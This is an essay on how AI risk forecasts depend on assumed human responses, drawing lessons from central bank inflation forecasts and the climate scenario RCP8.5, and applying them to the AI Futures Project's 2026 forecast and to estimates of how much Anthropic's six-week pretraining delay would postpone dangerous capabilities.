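| Karnofsky, 2023 | Serious attention to AI with goals of its own | Fixes for the faults that companies can see |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A halt to building superintelligence | Nearly everything else |
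| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Emergency limits on who may build AI | Laws, courts, slow adoption and gradual adaptation |

Someone could accept both Cotra's argument and Shah's 90% if they expected the researchers in Shah's scenario to notice the early deceptions and add the countermeasures that Cotra took out. They could accept both Shah's 90% and Yudkowsky and Soares' claim only if they thought nobody would build superintelligence.

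### The chance of a response

A little arithmetic connects a no-intervention counterfactual with a forecast. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a disaster if nobody responds adequately, *p*₁ the chance if somebody does, and *r* the chance of an adequate response. The overall chance is

*P* = *r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *p*₀

Suppose Ruth and Karl agree that *p*₀ is 30%, *p*₁ is 5% and *r* is 80%. Then *P* is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. Ruth tells a journalist that the risk is 30%, and Karl says it is 10%. The journalist reports a deep split among experts, even though Ruth and Karl hold the same beliefs.

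In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, in the next hundred years. He put it at one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI. These were his best guesses with humanity's likely responses included. He thought the total risk would be about one in three if concern and spending stayed at their 2020 levels, but he expected people to do enough to halve it.

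Ord didn't publish values for *r* and *p*₁, but the formula limits them. Even if an adequate response removed all the danger, *r* would have to be 50% to bring the risk down from one in three to one in six. If a response still left a 10% risk, *r* would have to be about 71%. Ord's one in six is often quoted as an alarming number, and it is, even though Ord reached it by assuming that humanity will probably respond quite well.

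Christiano gave two such figures in a single answer in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them down. The first figure must therefore include some chance that they do slow down. It is also a much more serious claim than his 10% estimate from 2019, which covered the whole future.

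Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admits that few people share his opinion. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the interview by saying that developers will probably not slow down much and that the risk is then above 10%. Christiano made only the second claim. The claim that developers will probably not slow down much is a low estimate of *r*, and anyone who accepts it should also use the higher figure as a forecast, because *P* approaches *p*₀ as *r* approaches zero.

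The formula is too simple in two ways that matter for AI. Responses come in degrees, and an optimist can easily combine the high probability of a weak response with the low risk that would follow a strong one. Here is Ruth and Karl's example again with the 80% split up:

| Response | Chance of it | Risk of disaster if it happens | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
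| Modest | 60% | 20% | 12 points |
| None | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| Total | 100% | | 19% |

The chance of some response is still 80%, but the overall risk is 19%, nearly twice what Karl told the journalist. He had counted every modest response as a strong one.

The gap between *p*₀ and *p*₁ can also be larger than the effect of a response. If Shah is right, gradual progress makes AI less dangerous and also gives people the warnings that lead them to respond. Worlds with a response would then be safer partly because progress in them was gradual. In the two-way version of the example, raising *r* from 80% to 90% lowers the risk by 2.5 points in the calculation. If a campaigner raised *r* that much by lobbying, the risk might fall by less, because lobbying doesn't make progress more gradual.

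Of the three inputs, AI forecasters are probably least equipped to estimate *r*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions, such as the progression from text predictors to chatbots and then to agents, held up well, but its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly failed. A superb record of forecasting model capabilities is therefore little evidence that a forecaster can predict whether parliaments will act on them.

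### Sleepwalk bias and forecasts that defeat themselves

Stefan Schubert, a researcher in philosophy and psychology, argued in 2016 that people who predict disasters tend to set *r* too low. He called this sleepwalk bias, because they assume that humanity will sleepwalk into the disaster. Marx, for instance, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a revolution. Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend takes less thought than working out how millions of people will react to it, and a warning of what will happen unless people act is easily mistaken for a prediction.

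The millennium bug is a popular example. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures. An inflated *p*₀ may therefore explain some of the gap between the warning and the outcome, but nobody can rerun the date change without the repairs to find out how much.

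People do sometimes fail to act in time. Fishermen and some scientists warned for years that the cod off Newfoundland were disappearing, but Canada closed the fishery only in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. To measure forecasters' bias properly, somebody would need a representative list of old warnings, including forgotten ones. Schubert claimed only that forecasters are too gloomy on average, and accepted that other considerations could outweigh this. For AI, an obvious one is speed, because a threat that develops within a year might give legislators no chance to respond, while one that develops over decades gives them several.

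A forecast can also change *r* by being published. The online essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes this problem for climate scientists, whose dire predictions prompted spending on green technology and new regulation that made the predictions less likely to come true. If the scientists had announced milder predictions that accounted for those measures, people might have been less willing to take them.

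A numerical version shows how this works. Keep *p*₀ at 30% and *p*₁ at 5%, and suppose that the chance of a response is 40% plus two percentage points for every point of risk in the published forecast:

| Published forecast | Chance of a response | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 13.3% | 67% | 13.3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% |

The reassuring forecast and the alarming one both become false once people read them and respond. A forecast of 13.3% stays accurate even after everyone has read it. A commenter on the essay points out that such a number must exist whenever the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, so an honest forecaster usually has an accurate forecast to publish.

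Forecasters are still tempted to exaggerate, because the least accurate forecast in the table produces the safest world. Hanson warned in 2019 that, in the long term, people who hear confident predictions of doom that don't come true will learn to ignore arguments about AI risk and respond less to the next warning.

Counting on a response is dangerous for the opposite reason. A minister might read Karl's 10%, conclude that other people are handling the problem, and cancel a new inspection agency. But Karl's 80% chance of an adequate response took that agency into account. If cancelling it cuts that chance to 40%, the risk doubles to 20%. The minister's mistake was to treat the forecast as independent of the ministry's own decision.

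The essay recommends publishing conditional forecasts instead, for example 30% without a response and 5% with one. Neither number becomes false when people react, and officials can use the difference to see how much their reaction could achieve. But a hospital or pension fund, which can do little to influence the response, can't use that difference to decide what to prepare for. These institutions need *P*, while the people whose decisions make up *r* should look first at *p*₀ and *p*₁. A forecaster can serve both groups by publishing all three inputs.

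### Central banks and constant interest rates

Central banks face the same difficulty when they forecast inflation, because they respond to inflation themselves. They raise interest rates to make borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and eventually inflation. An inflation forecast therefore needs an assumption about the bank's own future decisions. In a 2009 paper, the economist Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, set out three possible assumptions: rates stay at their latest level, rates follow the path financial markets expect, or rates follow a path the bank chooses.

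Most central banks began by assuming constant interest rates in their inflation forecasts, which therefore showed what would happen if the bank left rates alone. If the target was 2% and the forecast for two years ahead was 3.5%, the committee could see that it probably needed to raise rates, and it could explain the decision to the public by pointing to the gap. It also didn't have to reveal, or even agree on, what it would do next.

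This worked badly when everybody could see that rates were about to change. Exchange rates and long-term borrowing costs already reflected the rises that investors expected, and forecasters fed those prices into models that assumed no rises, so the forecasts rested on conflicting assumptions. The forecasts also couldn't easily be checked against events. When inflation came in at 2.2%, the 3.5% forecast might have been a bad one, or a good one that the bank had acted on.

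Goodhart connects the move away from assuming constant rates with the period between 2004 and 2006, when many central banks were planning steady increases. The Bank of England began to emphasise forecasts based on market expectations in 2004, and the European Central Bank adopted market expectations in its forecasts in 2006. Norway's central bank went further in 2005 and published its own intended rate path, as New Zealand's had done since the 1990s. Sweden's did the same in 2007.

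The newer forecasts pose a milder version of the minister's trap. A forecast of 2% inflation that assumes two rate rises doesn't justify leaving rates alone, because inflation would be higher without the rises. Central bankers avoid this mistake fairly easily because they put the rises into the forecast themselves. The Bank of England also kept publishing a constant-rate projection beside its main one, so readers could see both numbers and the assumption behind each.

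AI forecasters should follow that practice, but they can't be as confident as a central bank. A central bank controls the response it is forecasting, has used the same tool many times and can adjust it every few weeks. An AI forecaster has to guess what several companies and governments will do with measures that mostly don't exist yet, so *r* is much more uncertain and a forecast that relies on it deserves less trust.

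### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland and his colleagues all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define that milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather have AI alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

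METR's report on Anthropic was their most important evidence. They calculate from it that AI itself is making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several methods of extrapolation:

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
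|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much of Anthropic's research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff report about their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The first three rows leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the date earlier. But staff may overstate their productivity gains, and the February date moves later once the model also has to match the slower pace of May 2026.

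Other forecasters dispute the conclusion but not the condition. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research and doesn't show that an automated researcher would soon produce AI better than experts at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as a baseline scenario instead of a possibility. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar disagreement about whether AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, thinks this is more likely than not, while the researcher Ege Erdil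 gives it about 20%.

The forecast's only condition is that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Safety research, better security and ordinary regulation can all continue, and accidental delays such as a chip shortage can still happen. That scenario is quite different from a world in which nobody acts. The forecast does not include a probability that the condition will hold.

Including the chance of a slowdown could easily reverse a forecast's main conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall figure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Arrival in 2027 is now less likely than not, even though the forecaster's opinion about the technology hasn't changed.

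The forecasters are also trying to make their own condition false, since the same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies paused in spring 2027 and no such AI appeared, nobody could say whether the forecast had been right. Critics may well call it a false alarm, and the forecasters could blame a miss on any delay, however small. Defining "substantial" in writing now would protect both sides.

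Larsen and Dean propose a rule that companies devote at most 15% of their computing power to making AI more capable. They estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid, self-reinforcing phase of AI progress by a year, so it would surely count as an intervention. A three-month industry-wide pause is harder to classify, and whether it counts should be decided in advance.

There is demand for a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. These are reasons to put *r* above zero. They are weaker evidence that it is high, because *Pacing the Frontier* also says that competitive pressure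 discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist yet.

People who want a slowdown also disagree about how much would be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and reads Amodei as hoping to achieve it mainly through measures within the United States. Amodei can reasonably use a higher *r* than Lifland because he is asking for something easier. Their estimates of the remaining risk, *p*₁, would also have to refer to those different responses.

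The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no slowdown, so an employer planning staff numbers for 2028 should combine it with an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. A legislator voting on whether to impose a slowdown should use the forecast as written, because the vote will help decide whether that assumption holds.

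## How a high-end climate scenario came to be called business as usual

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and quoting it without that condition changes the claim. Climate researchers lost a similar qualification from their best-known scenario, RCP8.5, and took about fifteen years to correct the mistake. Its developers placed it near the top of the range of futures without climate policy, but hundreds of later papers presented it as "business as usual", the future the world was heading for.

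### A scenario for testing climate models

Climate models need a description of future greenhouse gases as an input. After the IPCC's 2007 report, researchers wanted to replace scenarios from the late 1990s. Modellers needed the new scenarios by 2010 to have results ready for the next report in 2013, but complete ones, with matching assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, would take longer. Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that researchers therefore picked four existing pathways as a stopgap and called them Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5) is the *radiative forcing* in 2100, a measure of the extra heat the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre.

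Each run of a climate model takes a lot of computing time, so the modellers wanted a few pathways with clearly different results. Strong warming is also easier to tell apart from natural variation. According to E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say*, the climate scientist Bob Kopp considered RCP8.5 very useful because researchers want to know how their models simulate a world 5°C warmer. These are good reasons to run a scenario whether or not its emissions are likely.

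*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) combined high population growth with slow income growth and modest improvements in technology, and included no target for limiting climate change. In its scenario, carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100, mostly because people burn several times as much coal. About 90% of the published scenarios without climate policy had lower radiative forcing, although about 40 scenarios reached a similar level. The researchers who compiled the four pathways did not assign a likelihood to any of them.

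### From "a baseline" to "the baseline"

Energy modellers call any scenario without climate policy a baseline, and they had published many. Riahi and colleagues used the word in that sense. In a passage that Kummer (2015) quotes, they also described RCP8.5 as "a relatively conservative business as usual case". Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer that RCP8.5 was at the high end of the possible baselines.

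Most people who used the scenarios never saw the other baselines. Climate scientists, and researchers who studied floods, crops or reefs, had four pathways, and only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy. It was the obvious choice for anyone who wanted to know what would happen without such policy. This is probably how people came to treat one baseline among several as the only one, and then as a prediction.

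The meaning of the label kept changing. In 2020 a paper on coral reefs, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, called RCP8.5 the business-as-usual scenario but explained that it assumed no future efforts to cut emissions. A 2021 study of South Korea, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, described RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue. Continuing current emissions would be a status quo baseline, much milder than RCP8.5, in which emissions triple.

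The Korean researchers then estimated what climate policy could achieve by comparing damage under RCP8.5 with damage under RCP4.5. The designers of the RCPs had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three, because the four pathways came from different models with different assumptions about population, the economy and technology. Part of the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 therefore comes from those assumptions rather than climate policy. Riahi and colleagues had already demonstrated a sounder method, which was to keep RCP8.5's population and economy, add climate policies of different strengths, and measure the change.

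In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) blame the IPCC for labelling RCP8.5 as the set's only business-as-usual scenario, against its own guidance. Hausfather emphasises poor communication between energy-system modellers and climate modellers. Both accounts are probably right, but the mistake was also a likely result of giving users a set with only one no-policy scenario.

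In 2000, the IPCC published a set of scenarios without likelihoods and emphasised four of them, so that readers would not take a middle one as the best guess. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policy analysts needed probabilities and would otherwise have to work them out for themselves. The history of RCP8.5 largely supports him, because its builders gave no likelihood and readers inferred one from the label "business as usual".

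### The argument over coal and cumulative emissions

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, in which people turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. Pielke and Ritchie trace this assumption to 1980s reports of almost unlimited cheap coal in China and Siberia. Actual coal use had been roughly flat since 2013.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters took the criticism to a wider audience in *Nature* in January 2020. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, but didn't object to studying it as a worst case. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, replied that he was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't find the change very substantive. He was right that a new label would not change any climate model's results, but it does affect what people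 conclude from them, including how much progress they think the world has made.

Later that year Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5, in an argument their institute sets out in *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. Total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5's, and they found that the scenario was also the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. They added that many decisions depend on the next few decades, so emissions by 2100 matter less. That is a good point for a bank that issues 30-year mortgages on coastal houses, for example.

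Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, such as deforestation, which are hard to measure. They added that RCP8.5 was a poor guide to fossil fuel emissions. Schwalm and his colleagues maintained that total emissions were the right measure, because carbon dioxide warms the planet whatever its source.

Even a very close match over fifteen years is weak evidence about 2100. Peters had told Hausfather in 2019 that every scenario looks on track in its early years, because modellers start them all from the same base year. Suppose emissions start at 30 billion tonnes a year and grow by 1% a year in one scenario and 2% in another:

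| | 1% growth | 2% growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over the first 15 years | 483 billion tonnes | 519 billion tonnes | 7% |
| Emissions in year 95 | 77 billion tonnes | 197 billion tonnes | 155% |

RCP8.5 could therefore have been a reasonable choice for a study of the 2030s but a poor one for a study of the 2090s. The case for using it was strongest for near-term risks, and critics mainly objected to its use in projections for the end of the century.

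Estimates of RCP8.5's probability varied widely, partly because they used different conditions. One group of experts gave it a 5% chance in a world without climate policy, so its overall chance is lower once policy is possible. A study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35%. In 2024, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* found a chance well below 1% that emissions in 2100 would exceed those of RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5. Hausfather (2025) reports in *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* that the IPCC had by then concluded that such scenarios were considerably less likely than before, though not impossible.

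The high-end scenario's warming could still happen even if its emissions are unlikely. Thawing permafrost could release more greenhouse gas than the modellers assumed, and the climate could be more sensitive than their central estimate. Very high temperatures therefore remain reasonable to use as a stress test.

### The 2026 scenarios

In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the world's climate models replaced their existing set. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They released the final emissions data on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.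 The table shows his results for the old high scenario and four of the seven new ones.

| Scenario | What happens | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | Very high fossil fuel use | About 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High | Governments roll back climate policy and clean technology advances slowly | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
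| Medium-to-low | As Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero | 1,757 | 2.3°C |
| Very low | Emissions fall as fast as seems plausible | 310 | 1.6°C |

The Medium scenario is a current-policy baseline. It includes only policies that governments are officially implementing, so it excludes pledges not backed by such policies. In this scenario, technology continues to develop, and non-climate policies may too.

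Van Vuuren and colleagues try to prevent a repeat of this mistake. They write that High is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios, and that nobody should consider Medium the most likely. They also name the scenarios after their emissions, so readers can tell that High has high emissions without knowing about radiative forcing.

They assign no probabilities, because existing methods for doing so depend on subjective choices that many of their colleagues don't share, but they expect the scenarios at either end to be less likely than those in the middle. Readers have already begun to add their own judgments to this rough ranking. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, proposes the range from Medium-to-low to Medium as a reference and is sure that some people will treat High as a baseline despite the warning. Hausfather thinks governments will probably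 keep strengthening their policies, which would make Medium too high as a forecast.

All seven scenarios also leave out the damage that climate change will do to economies and ecosystems. Other researchers will use them to estimate that damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. The High scenario therefore has 3.3°C of warming but none of the resulting damage, which makes it an incomplete picture of the future.

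The new set contains no scenario without climate policy, so it leaves out the kind people would be most tempted to call "business as usual." But researchers also can't use the set to measure what past policies have achieved, which is one reason Grant and colleagues would keep a no-policy baseline.

### How much warming has progress prevented?

When RCP8.5 was dropped, President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Others could have concluded instead that climate action had already saved the world from RCP8.5. Both readings treat RCP8.5 as where the world was heading.

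Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, work out how much difference this makes. They used provisional data from the spring, in which current policies led to 2.8°C of warming by 2100:

1. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C. Measured against it, progress has cut expected warming by 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7°C.
2. The average scenario without climate policy leads to about 3.5°C. Measured against that, progress has cut expected warming by 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C.
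3. The remaining 1.0°C is the distance between an extreme baseline and an average one. No wind farm or carbon tax produced it.

A campaigner who used RCP8.5 as the baseline would therefore overstate progress by a factor of more than two. With September's figure of 2.9°C for current policies, the second subtraction gives 0.6°C. Hausfather still estimates it at around 0.7°C, but the figures are too rough for the difference to matter.

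The 0.7°C estimate is probably low. Researchers built most of the scenarios in that average in the late 2010s, after solar power had become much cheaper, so the baseline already includes some of the progress. Hausfather puts the middle of the no-policy scenarios from RCP8.5's time at about 4°C, which would make the reduction 1.2°C. Climate Action Tracker's projections provide a check that doesn't depend on a no-policy scenario. The group, which assesses governments' policies, projected 3.6°C of warming under the policies of 2015 and 2.6°C under those of 2026, a drop of 1.0°C. A fair estimate seems to be between 0.7 and 1.2°C, but Hausfather and colleagues stress that nobody can know the true baseline.

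The figure also reflects more than the effect of climate policy. Much of the improvement came from cheap solar panels, which would probably have become cheaper without the Paris Agreement. But governments also did much to lower their price. The US government paid for research in the 1970s, Germany and Japan subsidised panels in the 1990s and 2000s, and China later invested enormous sums. Subtracting the effect of technology to isolate the effect of policy would therefore remove some of the effect of policy too.

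A government considering whether to abandon its climate policies should instead subtract Medium's warming from High's, which gives 3.3 − 2.9 = 0.4°C. Part of that difference comes from High's slower technical progress. The difference is smaller than the progress already made partly because repealing a subsidy doesn't make solar panels expensive again.

### Improvement that a baseline takes for granted

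Roger Pielke Jr., who later criticised RCP8.5 for having too much coal in it, had earlier complained that climate baselines were too optimistic. Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008), in *Dangerous assumptions*, examined the no-policy scenarios behind the IPCC's 2007 report. Such scenarios multiply four quantities:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

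The last two usually fall as technology improves, and the IPCC's modellers assumed that they would keep falling even without climate policy. A fall of 1% a year in energy use per unit of income compounds to a 63% fall over a century.

To measure how much these assumptions lowered projected emissions, Pielke, Wigley and Green built a frozen-technology baseline, in which the world meets all its future energy needs with 1990 technology. In the median case, holding carbon dioxide in the air at about 500 parts per million would require cutting 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon from that baseline by 2100. The IPCC's scenarios assumed that 77% of this cut, or about 1,550 billion tonnes, would come from automatic improvement, which left only about 460 billion tonnes to climate policy. Across the individual scenarios, the automatic share ranged from 57% to 96%.

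Evidence from the early 2000s suggested that energy efficiency wasn't improving as projected. The world's energy use per unit of income rose between 2000 and 2005, although every scenario had it falling over the decade. China's emissions were growing by an estimated 11–13% a year, while the scenarios had Asia's growing by less than 5%.

A critic in Grist's *A decarbonization story part 1* replied that the longer historical record contradicted their conclusions. Five unusual years are thin evidence about a century. The frozen baseline, which holds technology at its 1990 level, is still useful for showing how much improvement is needed in total, whoever pays for it, though it was never a serious forecast. The IPCC's scenarios show only how much policy has to add if everything else improves as assumed. A finance minister who sees only the policy figure may cut the research budget that the assumed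 improvement depends on.

An AI baseline can hide work in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems would cause 1,000 serious accidents in 2030 with today's safeguards, and that a government wants no more than 50. Its analysts expect companies to improve their safeguards enough to prevent 800, so their baseline has 200 accidents. They report that 150 remain to be prevented. Meeting the target actually requires preventing 950, and their report leaves out about 84% of that work. If the companies lose interest, the government will miss its target by a wide margin even if its own programme prevents all 150.

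In the climate example, better technology mostly reduces the harm, but in AI, technical progress makes systems more capable as well as better protected. A baseline that froze all of that progress would leave out the added danger from more capable systems. To show how much future safety work a forecast assumes, the baseline should freeze the safeguards and let the models improve.

### What AI forecasters can learn from RCP8.5

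Anyone who publishes an AI scenario should state its purpose and its place in the range wherever people are likely to quote it, including in the title. Riahi's qualification was in his paper, and it made little difference to readers who met the scenario elsewhere. People have arguably begun to treat an AI scenario as the forecast already, with the talk of superintelligence in 2027 that worries Mowshowitz. Publishing a severe scenario alongside a mid-range one would also help, because readers who receive only one will treat it as the forecast.

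The same subtraction applies to AI. Suppose a company's worst-case study predicts 500 frauds a month, its ordinary forecast without safeguards is 200, and 120 take place. The safeguards prevented about 80. If the company claims in a press release that they prevented 380, it is using the worst case as its baseline, the same mistake as calling RCP8.5 business as usual.

AI scenarios will go out of date much faster than climate scenarios. The previous climate scenarios used historical data up to 2015, and the climate model runs finished in 2020, so the first five years they projected had already passed. Researchers who study the effects of climate change had to wait even longer for the results. The 2026 scenarios use data up to 2023 and diverge only from 2026, but their numbers still changed before anyone could use them. Pielke calculates that fossil fuel emissions in the High scenario fell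 by about a fifth between the April placeholder and the final version.

A delay of this length would make most AI scenarios badly out of date. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models roughly triples in six months, and many studies take longer than that to write and publish. Forecasters can limit this problem by publishing the rule that generates the scenario along with the numbers, so that later readers can update the starting point.

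Climate researchers can add up the coal, oil and gas that each country burns, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has practically the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from. Critics of RCP8.5 could therefore compare its coal use with the real figure each year. AI forecasters have no such common unit. Computing power, numbers of users, test scores and reported accidents all measure different things, and a scenario can look accurate on one while being badly wrong on another. Anyone who writes an AI scenario should therefore name in advance the few measurements that would show it had failed.

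AI scenarios get tested sooner than climate scenarios because many of them describe the next two or three years. RCP8.5 stayed in use for about 15 years partly because most of what it described was still far in the future. A mislabelled AI scenario is unlikely to stay in use that long, but if a parliament passes a law because of it, the law could remain in force for that long.

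## Measuring what an AI policy would change

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A day later Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

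An estimate like this takes four steps, which work for any AI policy:

1. Describe the world without the policy. Here, Anthropic starts pretraining in November.
2. Describe the world with the policy. Pretraining starts in January, and the company's other research continues.
3. Decide how everyone else behaves in each world, including rival companies, customers and governments.
4. Choose an outcome, such as the date when AI reaches some dangerous ability, and subtract.

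Officials do much the same work when they follow government rules for regulatory baselines. The third step is especially hard for AI because developers watch and copy one another.

### How six weeks shrinks to three days

If Anthropic had sent all its researchers home for six weeks, it would have lost about six weeks of progress. But the estimate assumes that research and development continue. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) similarly argues that a related policy would have a modest effect because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

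An invented example shows how small the loss can be. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, the company works at the old speed for those 42 days and loses 42 × 6%, or about 2.5 days of progress. If the new model would make research 30% faster, the loss would be nearly 13 days. The AI Futures Project's model is far more elaborate, but its estimate must also depend on how much the delayed AI model would have helped.

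Companies also improve their models after pretraining, for example through reinforcement learning, and a delay in pretraining doesn't restrict that work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a common limit based partly on how well pretrained models predict text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he lists progress outside pretraining among the proposal's challenges.

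The effect of a pause also depends on what happens after it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified possibilities. A company that stops large training runs might later catch up to where it would have been, so that the pause causes no lasting delay. Or it might resume at its old pace, so that a six-week pause leaves it six weeks behind for good. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two but doesn't know where. The three-day estimate is very close to full catch-up, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

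*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that improvements to the group's model moved its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, a bigger change than new evidence had caused. Such a model can still be useful for measuring a policy's effect in days, because the effect is the difference between the forecasts with and without the policy, and an error that shifts both by the same amount cancels out. But an error about the importance of pretraining doesn't cancel, because pretraining is what differs between the two scenarios.

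The same group has modelled another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock used the group's model to study the same idea.

| Policy | Outcome postponed | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
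| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

A 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each model helps build the next, so the lost time adds up. Lifland's estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

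Amodei, however, calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But if Anthropic's research continues almost as fast during the delay, the company also loses only a few days of its lead, though it may still lose revenue by releasing a product later. Counting the sacrifice as six weeks and the benefit as three days mixes two models of the same delay.

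The date when dangerous capabilities arrive is also a narrow measure of a policy's success. Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve its next model's alignment and the security of its weights. If the extra security prevented even one theft of those weights, it could matter far more than a three-day delay. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, a change that an estimate of the pretraining delay alone leaves out.

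### When a rival belongs in the baseline

Lifland's summary of the estimate doesn't specify what other developers do during the six weeks. That matters if the outcome is the first dangerous system anywhere. Suppose Anthropic would build one on 1 June and a rival on 8 June. Even if Anthropic halted everything for six weeks, the first such system would arrive only a week later. In general, if Anthropic's date is *a*, the rival's date is *b* and Anthropic's own delay is *d*,

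delay to the first arrival = min(*a* + *d*, *b*) − min(*a*, *b*)

where "min" means the earlier of the two dates. If the rival was already ahead, the delay is zero. This is the sound part of the objection that "someone else will build it".

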